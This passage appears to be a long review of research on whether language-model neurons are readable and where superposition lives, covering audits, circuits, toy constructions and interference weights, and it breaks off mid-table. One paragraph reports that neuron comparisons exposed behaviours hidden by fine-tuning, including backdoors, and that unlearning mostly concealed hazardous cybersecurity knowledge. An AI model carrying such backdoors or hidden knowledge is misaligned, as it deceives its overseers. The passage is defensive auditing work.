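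There is also no obvious way to set the cut-off. Percentiles are the usual choice, but they can make neurons that respond to rare things look less readable than they are. If the word "Titanic" appears ten times in a million tokens, the top 3% of a Titanic neuron's activations will include 29,990 other tokens. A cut-off at half of the neuron's maximum activation might include only the ten. Cammarata prefers to base the cut-off on each neuron's own range instead of applying one standard to all of them. This is reasonable for understanding a particular neuron, but it makes an overall percentage of readable neurons harder for others to reproduce.

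Some neurons seemed to mix unrelated jobs because of the tools used to interpret them. On many of the tokens that made the Titanic neuron's jobs seem unrelated, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

Judging only by strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the sets he examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns that these samples were small. He once removed the overall score from the essay, but put a number back because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

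Africa describes the last 2 to 4% of poles as looking like arbitrary mixtures, but Cammarata says only that they are not yet understood. They may turn out to be readable, or they may be where unrelated features share a neuron. Either way, there are roughly 65,000 to 130,000 of them, since Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles across about 1.6 million neurons. The audit is good evidence for the strong-activation claim if other judges agree with its labels, but it supports the completeness claim much less.

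### Grouping a neuron's firings by what they do

Whether two triggers count as one concept is partly subjective. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid the problem by asking what a neuron does in the network, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

To study a neuron's strong firing, researchers trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They call this small network of causes and effects a subcircuit. They then cluster the neuron's subcircuits by similarity and call each cluster a mode. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. The others have only a few important modes. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

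The method has a precedent in image models. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) used a partial backward pass to find which lower-level neurons caused each of a neuron's strongest activations, then split the neuron into one feature for each group of causes. Dreyer presented this as a way to purify polysemantic neurons, whereas Tigges and colleagues use a similar idea to argue that few neurons need splitting.

Clustering can make almost anything look tidy if the clusters are broad enough, so Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines. A random direction is an arbitrary weighted mixture of many neurons. If neurons are the natural units, a random direction should combine the functions of its neurons and have many modes. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the clustering would be too coarse to provide evidence about neurons in particular.

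The number of modes also depends on how heavily the clustering weights causes relative to effects. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author presumably has different causes in the two cases, since one prompt is about security and the other about scripture, but its direct contribution to the stream is the same. Clustering mainly by causes would therefore give it two modes, while clustering mainly by effects would give it one.

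Minor modes of several neurons could also together represent a hidden feature, like the extra feature in the imaginary layer of 100 neurons. If the Colorado neuron and 50 others all had tornadoes as a minor mode, every neuron's description might leave tornadoes out, and researchers would have to compare minor modes across neurons to find the feature.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

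Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, another model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text.

A description that is much too broad can still score well when tested against random text. For example, the Colorado neuron could be described as a neuron for "US states". If half the test passages contain Colorado and the other half are random, and 4% of the random ones mention some state, this description would be right 98% of the time. Testing it on passages about Utah or Wyoming would expose the mistake.

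A judge with 95% accuracy could also be wrong about most of the firings it predicts in ordinary text, where most neurons seldom fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of the predicted firings would be real.

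The simulation test is harder and more informative. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, which damages the model's predictions, and replaced them with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 nats on some set of tokens and the best possible replacement would undo 0.08 of that, a typical simulation would undo about 0.058.

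A vague description could not score this well, because the simulated neuron has to fire on the right tokens at about the right strength. The missing 27% might come from small errors in strength, which wouldn't matter for understanding the neuron, or from functions the description leaves out. The score for one neuron also doesn't show what would happen in a simulation of a whole layer, where random errors would partly cancel but shared omissions would not.

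The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, but it doesn't rule out other triggers, since a neuron with two unrelated triggers could reach a record activation on either one. Tigges and colleagues claim only that a short description covers a neuron's important firings.

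### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap look at a neuron's output rather than the inputs that activate it. They describe the neuron as a context-gated steering vector because its output vector is fixed, and the input determines only when, how strongly and with which sign the neuron applies it. That vector could be simple even if the inputs that trigger it are varied.

They interpret these vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages the Jacobians from many positions in many texts into one linear map per layer, which turns a direction in the stream into a list of the words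 that direction promotes. For the neuron described earlier, in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the relevant word is "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is surprising if one expects neurons to be arbitrary mixtures, because a neuron that served two unrelated features would often need an output vector that helped both.

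The lens has limits that could affect this figure. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average, and described an improved version that mostly discards them. The noise could make a clean neuron look mixed or hide a second concept. The lens also works best for concepts that correspond to words, so it might miss an output that only helps later layers with an internal step. Because it averages over contexts, it gives each output vector the same interpretation in every text, even if later layers use the vector differently from one text to another.

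A second objection to reading neurons was that representations seem to change from layer to layer. If they changed completely, an output vector that meant "John" in layer 28 might mean something else when a neuron in layer 10 added it, and researchers would need a separate vocabulary for every layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them.

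They also addressed the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Recalling the name of the password cracker, for instance, might involve neurons for hacking tools, passwords and "John". Each of these makes sense on its own, so a person can still follow how the model recalls the name. In the "social security" example of 2023, by contrast, the neurons responded to many phrases with nothing obvious in common.

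Neurons have also been useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden, including backdoors. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and neurons helped show how. These successes show that neurons carry a lot of usable information, but they would also be possible in a network with some hidden features.

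### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers used sparse autoencoders partly because a model's behaviour seemed to depend on a few features but a huge number of neurons. Arora and colleagues found that much of this difference came from how researchers had compared the two.

They used a task that requires the model to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, "have" is right and "has" is wrong. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the model's parts by their influence on the choice of verb. They then tested a circuit of the k most influential parts on 40 new pairs by replacing every other part's activation with its average and measuring how much of the preference for the correct verb remained.

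They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness is the fraction of the preference that survives when only the circuit works normally, so a perfect circuit scores 1. If the full model favours "have" over "has" by 4 units, the model with everything averaged out has no preference, and the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. Their completeness score comes from the reverse experiment, in which they average out the circuit and leave the rest working. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task. (This is a property of a circuit for one task, and is separate from the completeness claim about descriptions of neurons.)

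For the neuron-based alternative to autoencoders, earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, which is the sum of the neurons' output vectors. The numbers in that output are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, and in Llama-3.1-8B this made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Neurons still needed slightly larger circuits than autoencoder features when the researchers ranked them with integrated gradients, the standard method. That method estimates a part's influence by changing its activation in small steps, and it can be noisy in deep models. The researchers then switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when assigning credit and needs one pass back through the network instead of the previous ten. They still ran the final tests on the original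 model. With RelP the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

This is a tiny fraction of the model's 459,000 neurons, and the number of distinct neurons is probably smaller still, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron twice if it appears at two positions in a sentence. They got supporting results with two Gemma 2 models, and with data that did not come in matched pairs. In a harder task, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step. Steering these neurons could change the model's answer.

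If the model spread grammatical number thinly across a whole layer, a circuit of 200 neurons could not have worked so well. But grammatical number matters in nearly every sentence, and the toy models suggest that common, important features are the most likely to get their own neurons. A small circuit also shows only which neurons matter for one task, and the same neurons may do other things in other texts. The experiment shows that tracing a behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

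### Does readable mean free of superposition?

These results make it hard to argue that neurons in modern language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures. But they don't rule out superposition in the layers, as an example with six neurons shows.

Six neurons can represent nine people if three stand for the names John, Paul and Mary, three stand for the occupations programmer, apostle and singer, and each person activates one name neuron and one occupation neuron. A later neuron that adds "John" and "programmer" and fires when the sum exceeds 1.5 will detect John the programmer, as long as only one person is present. Every neuron is readable and contributes one concept at a time, yet the "John" neuron helps represent three different people on different inputs.

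The layer has six dimensions. If the features are names and occupations, there are six of them and no superposition. If the features are people, there are nine, and two people who share a name or an occupation overlap by 0.5. The layer also has the characteristic weakness of superposition. When John the programmer and Paul the apostle are both present, four neurons are active, so the later neurons for John the apostle and Paul the programmer fire too.

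Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as something to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron. This definition favours counting people as features, at least well-known ones. It also counts specific cars, because in Cammarata's own experiments a small network has one general car neuron where a larger network has several neurons for specific cars. If the small network can still tell apart more kinds of car than it has dimensions for, it represents them in superposition even though all its neurons are readable.

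This kind of superposition is fairly harmless to interpretability. No neuron's description mentions John the programmer, but someone with all six descriptions could work out how the layer represents him. In the arrangement of nine neurons and twelve phrases described earlier, the phrases that share a neuron have nothing in common, so the neurons have no short descriptions to combine. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that language models mostly use the harmless kind, at least for the facts they traced.

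Their 1% figure concerns unrelated concepts in a single contribution, so it does not show how many features one contribution serves across different inputs. Polysemanticity is not proof of superposition either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways in which a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, including a compositional code in which the parts matter but their combinations are not features. We therefore cannot tell how many features a layer holds from whether a neuron in it is readable or polysemantic. Linsefors thinks that MLP neurons are free of superposition, but argues for this mainly from the noise that it would cause, rather than from how readable neurons are.

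### Objections from other researchers

Some critics thought Cammarata had claimed too much on too little evidence. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the basic difficulties no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

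Potts's criticism applies better to the essay than to the papers that followed in November, which report specific tests on named models. Hilton's figure is compatible with most neurons being readable. Labeling every neuron in a model would not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together to produce an answer.

inneratom-ai found a possible flaw in the evidence from mixture-of-experts models. In these models a component called the router decides which blocks of neurons, or experts, process each token. If the router sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the expert's neurons will look selective, because they never receive anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from the sorting.

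It is unclear how far this objection applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. inneratom-ai has not run the check on that model, and notes that the model's router depends much less on what the token is. The objection cannot explain the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that estimate.

A more general objection concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work from Goodfire but points out that interpretability was supposed to explain unexpected behaviour and help predict problems before they appear. A description can be accurate on ordinary text and wrong on the unusual inputs that lead to such behaviour. Shone and Dunlap cite an earlier finding that explanations of the same neuron change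 with the dataset. The text that Tigges and colleagues' agents wrote activates neurons more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token corpus, but it fits the existing descriptions. To find a trigger that a description omits, someone would have to search for inputs that make the neuron fire strongly but do not fit the description.

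## The case that superposition lies between layers, not in neurons

A network could have readable neurons and superposition in its residual stream, and Linsefors believes typical transformers do. She restricts the claim to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere.

If she is right, readable neurons and superposition coexist because they are in different places. A neuron's weak activations would then mostly be noise picked up from the crowded stream. Under the two-tier hypothesis from the SoLU experiment, by contrast, weak activations carry features that the network uses.

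### Why the stream is crowded

The three directions at 120 degrees from the first worked example show how this could work. Suppose three neurons in one layer each respond to one feature and add d1, d2 or d3 to a two-dimensional stream. Three neurons in the next layer read the stream along the same directions. The ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5, so all six neurons are monosemantic, yet the stream between them holds three features in two dimensions.

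Linsefors's second reason for her view is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, 112 neurons write to the stream for every dimension, and the stream also has to carry the tokens themselves and the output of every attention layer. Compression also harms the stream less, because it has no privileged basis and a later layer can read any direction in it as easily as any other.

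The stream can hold only a limited amount at once. Suppose k neurons add vectors of length 1 in random directions to a stream of d dimensions. Reading along one neuron's direction gives 1 plus noise of about √(k/d). With 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 0.1 for 40 active neurons, 0.3 for 400, and 1 for 4,096. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Its stream has 5,376 dimensions, so the noise would be about seven times the signal. Those neurons can't all be adding separately readable features. Many must add vectors in shared directions or contribute very little.

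### Twenty-one functions on seven neurons

Linsefors's first reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This problem occurs even in a tiny layer whose features share neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of features. The AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it for one pair as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Seven features form 21 pairs, so this method takes 21 neurons, each monosemantic.

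Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and makes it fire when at least two of them are present. To read the AND of a pair, you average the neurons whose subsets contain both features. With so few features, a carefully chosen arrangement does better than a random one. Here seven neurons, A to G, each add up four features, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
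|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features the neuron reads | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| Activation when 1 and 2 are present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation when 1, 2 and 3 are present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair of features appears together in exactly two neurons, and the pair's reading is the average of those two. When only features 1 and 2 are present, the reading for their pair, taken from F and G, is correctly 1. The reading for 1 and 5, taken from D and F, is 0.5 instead of 0. With at most two features present, false readings never exceed 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 always finds the right pair. Seven neurons can therefore detect 21 pairs, which would take 21 neurons if each pair had its own. The method fails when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, because 15 of the 21 pairs then read 1 and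 only three should.

This layer would be very hard to read. Neuron F fires at full strength for six different pairs, so if the features are unrelated, even its strongest activations have no short description. If language models computed this way on a large scale, Tigges and colleagues should not have found that most neurons have one dominant role.

The layer also produces a lot of noise. When 1 and 2 are present, ten other pairs get a reading of 0.5. If the layer writes each pair's reading to the stream along that pair's own direction, the true pair adds a vector of length 1 to the next layer's input. The ten false pairs together add a vector about 1.6 long, even if all the directions are perpendicular, which they are not in a crowded stream.

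A further layer could clean up each reading r by computing ReLU(4r − 3), which turns 0.5 into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. But this takes one neuron per pair, or 21 in all, and with 21 neurons there would be no need to share. Hänni and colleagues designed "error correction" layers that need fewer neurons. With them, a deep network d neurons wide can imitate a circuit about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, so sharing can in principle survive over many layers. Linsefors's third reason is that such correction is probably not worthwhile. That seems plausible for a language model with a few dozen layers, since a layer used to remove errors computes nothing new, but the theory does not settle the question.

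### How many neurons the computation needs

For larger numbers of features, Hänni and colleagues proved that random subsets can keep the error below any chosen level if there are enough neurons and only a few features are present at once. With m features, d neurons and at most s features present at once, the error is on the order of s² log² m / √d when only one feature of a pair is present. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many neurons, and doubling s makes the error about four times as large.

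The number of neurons needed for a given error ε grows like log⁸ m / ε² if the input features are not in superposition and, again ignoring logarithms, like √m / ε² if they are (the abstract gives a more cautious m^(2/3)). Even the first rate can give large numbers. For a million features and an error of 0.1, log⁸ m / ε² is about 130 billion, using natural logarithms and ignoring the unknown constant. The proof may well overestimate how many neurons are needed, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in the limit of large sizes. Still, the theorem doesn't show that a layer of 14,336 neurons could benefit from the trick.

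Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied a stricter problem. Their inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition, and the network must compute any chosen list of m′ pairs without errors. They proved that this takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, and built a network that does it with about √m′ · log m′. Ignoring constants, a million pairs would need at least about 4,500 neurons, and their network would use about 20,000.

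The lower limit comes from a counting argument, which is easiest to follow for a related task, rearranging m features into a new order. There are m! possible orders. A network that can be set to produce any of them needs at least m! different weight settings, and distinguishing these takes about m log m bits. A layer connecting n neurons to n others has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of m log m. This limit doesn't apply to computing every possible pair, because that is a single fixed task and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

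It follows that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas they can store a number that grows exponentially with n. This gap supports part of Linsefors's case. The stream mainly stores and carries features, so it can use nearly perpendicular directions far more than the neurons can, because they have to compute. But n²/log n is much larger than n, so this limit does not prevent features from sharing neurons. Adler and Shavit's construction depends on very few features being present at once. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, allowing v of them multiplies the resources it needs by about v × 2^v, which is about 10,000 for ten features and 21 million for twenty.

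### Do trained networks compute this way?

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Hänni and colleagues also proved that an observer can read off the AND of any pair from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. They take this as a sign that real networks may well use the construction. The result also means that a readable AND is poor evidence that a network has learned to compute it, since the AND would be readable in an untrained network too.

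Experiments with small trained networks give mixed evidence. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The model did better than it could have by computing 50 of the functions and ignoring the rest. But its residual stream mixed the inputs slightly, which changed its training targets, and the model gained its advantage by exploiting that mixing. The advantage grew with more mixing and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

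One of Adler and Shavit's techniques gives each output a group of neurons that overlaps with the groups of other outputs. They report that Adler and others later found this technique in toy networks trained in the ordinary way. But *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trains a toy model to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, describes the result as dense circuits. The theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to keep irrelevant inputs away from each neuron, so a trained network might share neurons in a way that neither set of proofs describes.

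Real language models also show some evidence of sharing. The three neurons that jointly pick out "social security" in an early layer of a Pythia model look much like F and G in the table. Linsefors's claim is hard to defend for layers like that one, unless these neurons turn out to have something simpler in common.

Her fourth reason comes from parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Turner and colleagues write that the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any given input. A successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses the simplest kind of component, which reads one direction and writes one direction, and switches components off at random to estimate which ones matter. Linsefors cites a more recent method, VPD, which found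 fewer live components in MLP layers than there are neurons. If many circuits shared each neuron, you might expect more components than neurons.

The seven-neuron layer shows why this evidence isn't conclusive. Its input weights split into seven components, each linking one feature to the four neurons that read it. Only two components matter when two features are present, so this is an excellent decomposition by the standards above. It has no more components than the layer has neurons, yet the layer computes 21 functions. Counting components in the input weights may therefore show how many features a layer reads but not how many it computes. A low count in the output weights would be stronger evidence, since the layer's results have to pass through those weights.

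### More facts than neurons

Language models store more facts than they have neurons, but Linsefors holds that they can do this without superposition. There are good reasons to think the number of facts is a weaker objection to her view than it seems.

The first reason is that storing a fact depends more on having enough weights than on having a neuron for it. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments which found that language models store F facts in on the order of F log F parameters, close to the theoretical minimum. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights. If each weight held one bit and each fact took 20 bits, enough to pick one answer out of a million, a single neuron's weights could hold about 600 facts.

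This does not show that the neurons would be clean. Garcia and colleagues treated an MLP as a Hebbian memory and worked out how to build it, without training, so that it stores facts at the best possible rate. A Hebbian memory adds together one pattern of weights for every fact, so each weight normally helps store many facts. Linsefors thinks that this, or something close to it, doesn't happen in neurons.

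Another possibility is that facts are combinations, like the people represented by name and occupation neurons in the earlier example. Shone and Dunlap's traces of how models recall facts fit this idea. Linsefors uses "superposition" to mean a way of storing extra features that relies on directions being almost perpendicular. Two people who share a name have directions that overlap by 0.5, so such a code arguably falls outside her definition, even though it can represent far more people than it has neurons. Her disagreement with people who see superposition in such codes is therefore partly about what the word means. She also thinks the concept is not very useful in practice.

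### Connections that nobody intended

Suppose Linsefors is right and every neuron has one clear role. A researcher might then hope to read the network like a program by listing which neurons affect which. The natural measure of a connection is the dot product of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's input weights, which gives the first neuron's direct effect on the second in every text. Researchers call this dot product a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it.

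In the earlier example with a two-dimensional stream, the virtual weight between matching neurons is 1, and the one between any other two is −0.5. The negative weights are a side effect of fitting three directions into a plane. Anthropic researchers had already studied such accidental connections in a toy model in 2025 and called them interference weights. Turner and colleagues define them as interactions through the stream, between interpretable parts of a model, that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour.

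In a wider stream, each accidental connection is weaker, but there are many more of them. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. A neuron near the end of Llama-3.1-8B has more than 400,000 neurons before it, and the largest of that many random overlaps would be around 0.07. If the connections that matter to this neuron are weaker than that, accidental connections will come first in a list of its strongest inputs.

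The network can tolerate these connections because many of them never have an effect. A large virtual weight from a neuron for French to a neuron for Java code does nothing if the French neuron is never active when it could change whether the Java neuron activates. Anthropic had observed in Claude 3.5 Haiku that many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the units they connected were never active together.

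### Measuring interference in a small transformer

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a real but tiny language model with one layer, 1,024 neurons, a stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. They then wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions, which expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

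They measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. In the simplest case, a weight adds an amount a to the score of a single token that currently has probability p, and its effectiveness on that occasion is

½ a² p(1 − p)

If a is 1, this is about 0.1 when the token has a probability of 0.3, but 0.00005 when the probability is one in 10,000. A large weight can have almost no effect if the token it promotes is never plausible at the time. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove it. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because the model predicts better without it.

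One of their examples is the model's attempt to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to a prediction promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing this weight could only improve the model. The weight does little damage in practice because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from the same token. When the weights are sorted by effectiveness, the correct continuation, "E", rises to second place.

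This example matters for Linsefors's argument because the path from "IN" to "utions" passes through no neurons, so the connection can't be a side effect of polysemantic neurons or a faulty transcoder. This path has 16.8 million possible connections from one token to another, but only about 2.1 million parameters determine them, so the model can't set each one separately.

The size of a virtual weight was often a bad guide to its importance. For a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest weights promoted Arabic script. For a feature that responds to line breaks, the largest inputs came from a token's position in the text, but a second path through the attention layer almost exactly cancelled them. For a Chinese feature, however, the largest weights promoted characters that do occur in Chinese text.

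Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights worsened performance by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% worsened it by less than 0.1 nats. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Among weights of intermediate effectiveness, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together and couldn't be told apart by effectiveness.

The network was still complicated after interference was removed. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Retaining 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of all the virtual weights, or eight million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would require fewer weights. They did not try using the neurons themselves as units, so we can't infer from their count how many useful connections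 there would be between readable neurons.

The model is also a poor match for the networks Linsefors has in mind. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, and further training might have removed some of the harmful weights. On the other hand, it has only four neurons per dimension of its stream, compared with 112 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What would remain unreadable

Even if a researcher had a correct description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, they would still have to sort through about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, each joined by at least one virtual weight. The model has only 8 billion parameters, so most of these weights cannot have been set independently. The descriptions would help somewhat, since a link from "password" to "hacking tools" is more plausible than one to "French". But some surprising links are real, and a plausible link may never have any effect.

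The contents of the stream would be hard to read too. Attention layers and later neurons respond to directions in the stream, and the outputs of many neurons can add up to a direction that matches no single neuron's output. A researcher could describe every neuron's contribution correctly and still not know which combinations the later layers use.

Both problems are much smaller for any particular text. Multiplying each virtual weight by the activation of the neuron it comes from gives its contribution on that text, and connections from inactive neurons contribute nothing. Turner and colleagues note that researchers first began tracing circuits one prompt at a time to avoid interference weights. However, each trace explains only one prompt. A connection that had no effect on any text a researcher tried may still matter in an unusual one, if it connects two neurons that are almost never active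 at the same time.

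## Networks built to have readable neurons

Instead of interpreting a network that is hard to read, researchers can train one designed to have readable neurons. Architecture clearly matters, since Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became readable at the same size. But SoLU made strong activations easier to read and may have left superposition in the weak ones. It is also unclear whether later designs remove superposition, move it to another part of the network, or change only what an observer sees.

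### Different solutions with the same loss

The simplest change is to how training starts. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained small networks to recover features that were already in superposition. Each input began as 512 features, with about eight active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons was trained to recover the original 512 values.

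In this experiment, a neuron counted as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when the features were presented one at a time. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the adjustments made in training) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to more than half of the features.

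The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which act as thresholds. With eight features active in 64 dimensions, interference typically shifts the reading of an absent feature by about 0.2, and these neurons responded to their own feature only above a strength of about 0.4. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all the biases at about −1. No neuron fires at first with biases this low, so they let the biases shrink slowly toward zero until neurons began to fire and could be trained. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

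Even these networks kept 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons slightly raised the output for every feature, in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. This helps because the best guess for an uncertain feature is a little above zero. Each of the 65 neurons responds to a great many features, but their combined function is simple enough for a person to describe.

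Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks that started from negative biases did slightly worse than the more polysemantic ones. With more than 512, enough for every feature to have its own neuron, they did slightly better. But extra neurons take extra computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by leaving out connections at random, but the loss rose too much for this to be worthwhile.

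The network as a whole still has superposition. In another version of the task, the output was also only 64 numbers, so 512 features entered and left the layer in superposition. The networks still learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. Linsefors expects this arrangement in transformers, and training produced it here when the biases started negative and there were enough neurons.

### Why a model may do better with a polysemantic neuron

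These toy networks were trained on squared error. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and Bricken and colleagues found that this makes readable neurons harder to get. Before turning to sparse autoencoders, they trained language models with very few active neurons, in some cases only one at a time. A layer with one active neuron cannot combine neurons to represent extra features, so it has no superposition, but its neurons were still not cleanly readable.

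Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. These never occur together, and each is followed by its own token. The table gives the squared error summed over the four predicted probabilities.

| Neuron fires on | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
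| A | A | B, C or D, 1/3 each | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B, 1/2 each | C or D, 1/2 each | 0.69 | 0.5 |

If the neuron fires only on A, the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and ⅓ otherwise, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always gives the correct token a probability of ½, for a loss of ln 2. Cross-entropy is therefore lower with the polysemantic neuron, while squared error is the same in both cases.

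The difference grows with the number of features. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, exactly one of which is active on each token, and there are 1,000 mutually exclusive, equally common features. If 99 features each have their own neuron and the other 901 share the last one, the loss is 6.13 nats. If every neuron has ten features, the loss is only 2.30 nats. The squared error is 0.9 in both cases, because it depends only on how many groups the layer distinguishes, not on how evenly it divides the features among them.

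When features share a neuron in this way, the layer does not represent them individually, so no later analysis of its activations could separate them.

The counterexample depends on how often its features occur and what they predict. If A occurred half the time and the others a sixth of the time each, the loss would be 0.55 nats for a neuron that fired on A alone and 0.61 for one that fired on A and B, so the most common feature would get its own neuron. The example also makes every pairing equally good, because each feature predicts a different token. In real text, French and Spanish share more likely next words than French and Java code do. A neuron that had to cover two of the three would do better with the two languages, and a person could describe it as a neuron for Romance languages. This is consistent with Cammarata's very narrow layers, which grouped related concepts and stayed readable.

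Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic. Their argument is strongest when features far outnumber neurons, so a much wider layer might be nearly monosemantic.

### Letting only a few neurons fire

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried such a layer in a five-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons. After the ReLU, a function called TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. SoLU only shrinks weak activations, but TopK leaves at most eight neurons with any output, so later layers cannot receive a faint pattern spread over hundreds of neurons.

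In the readability test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in new examples.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
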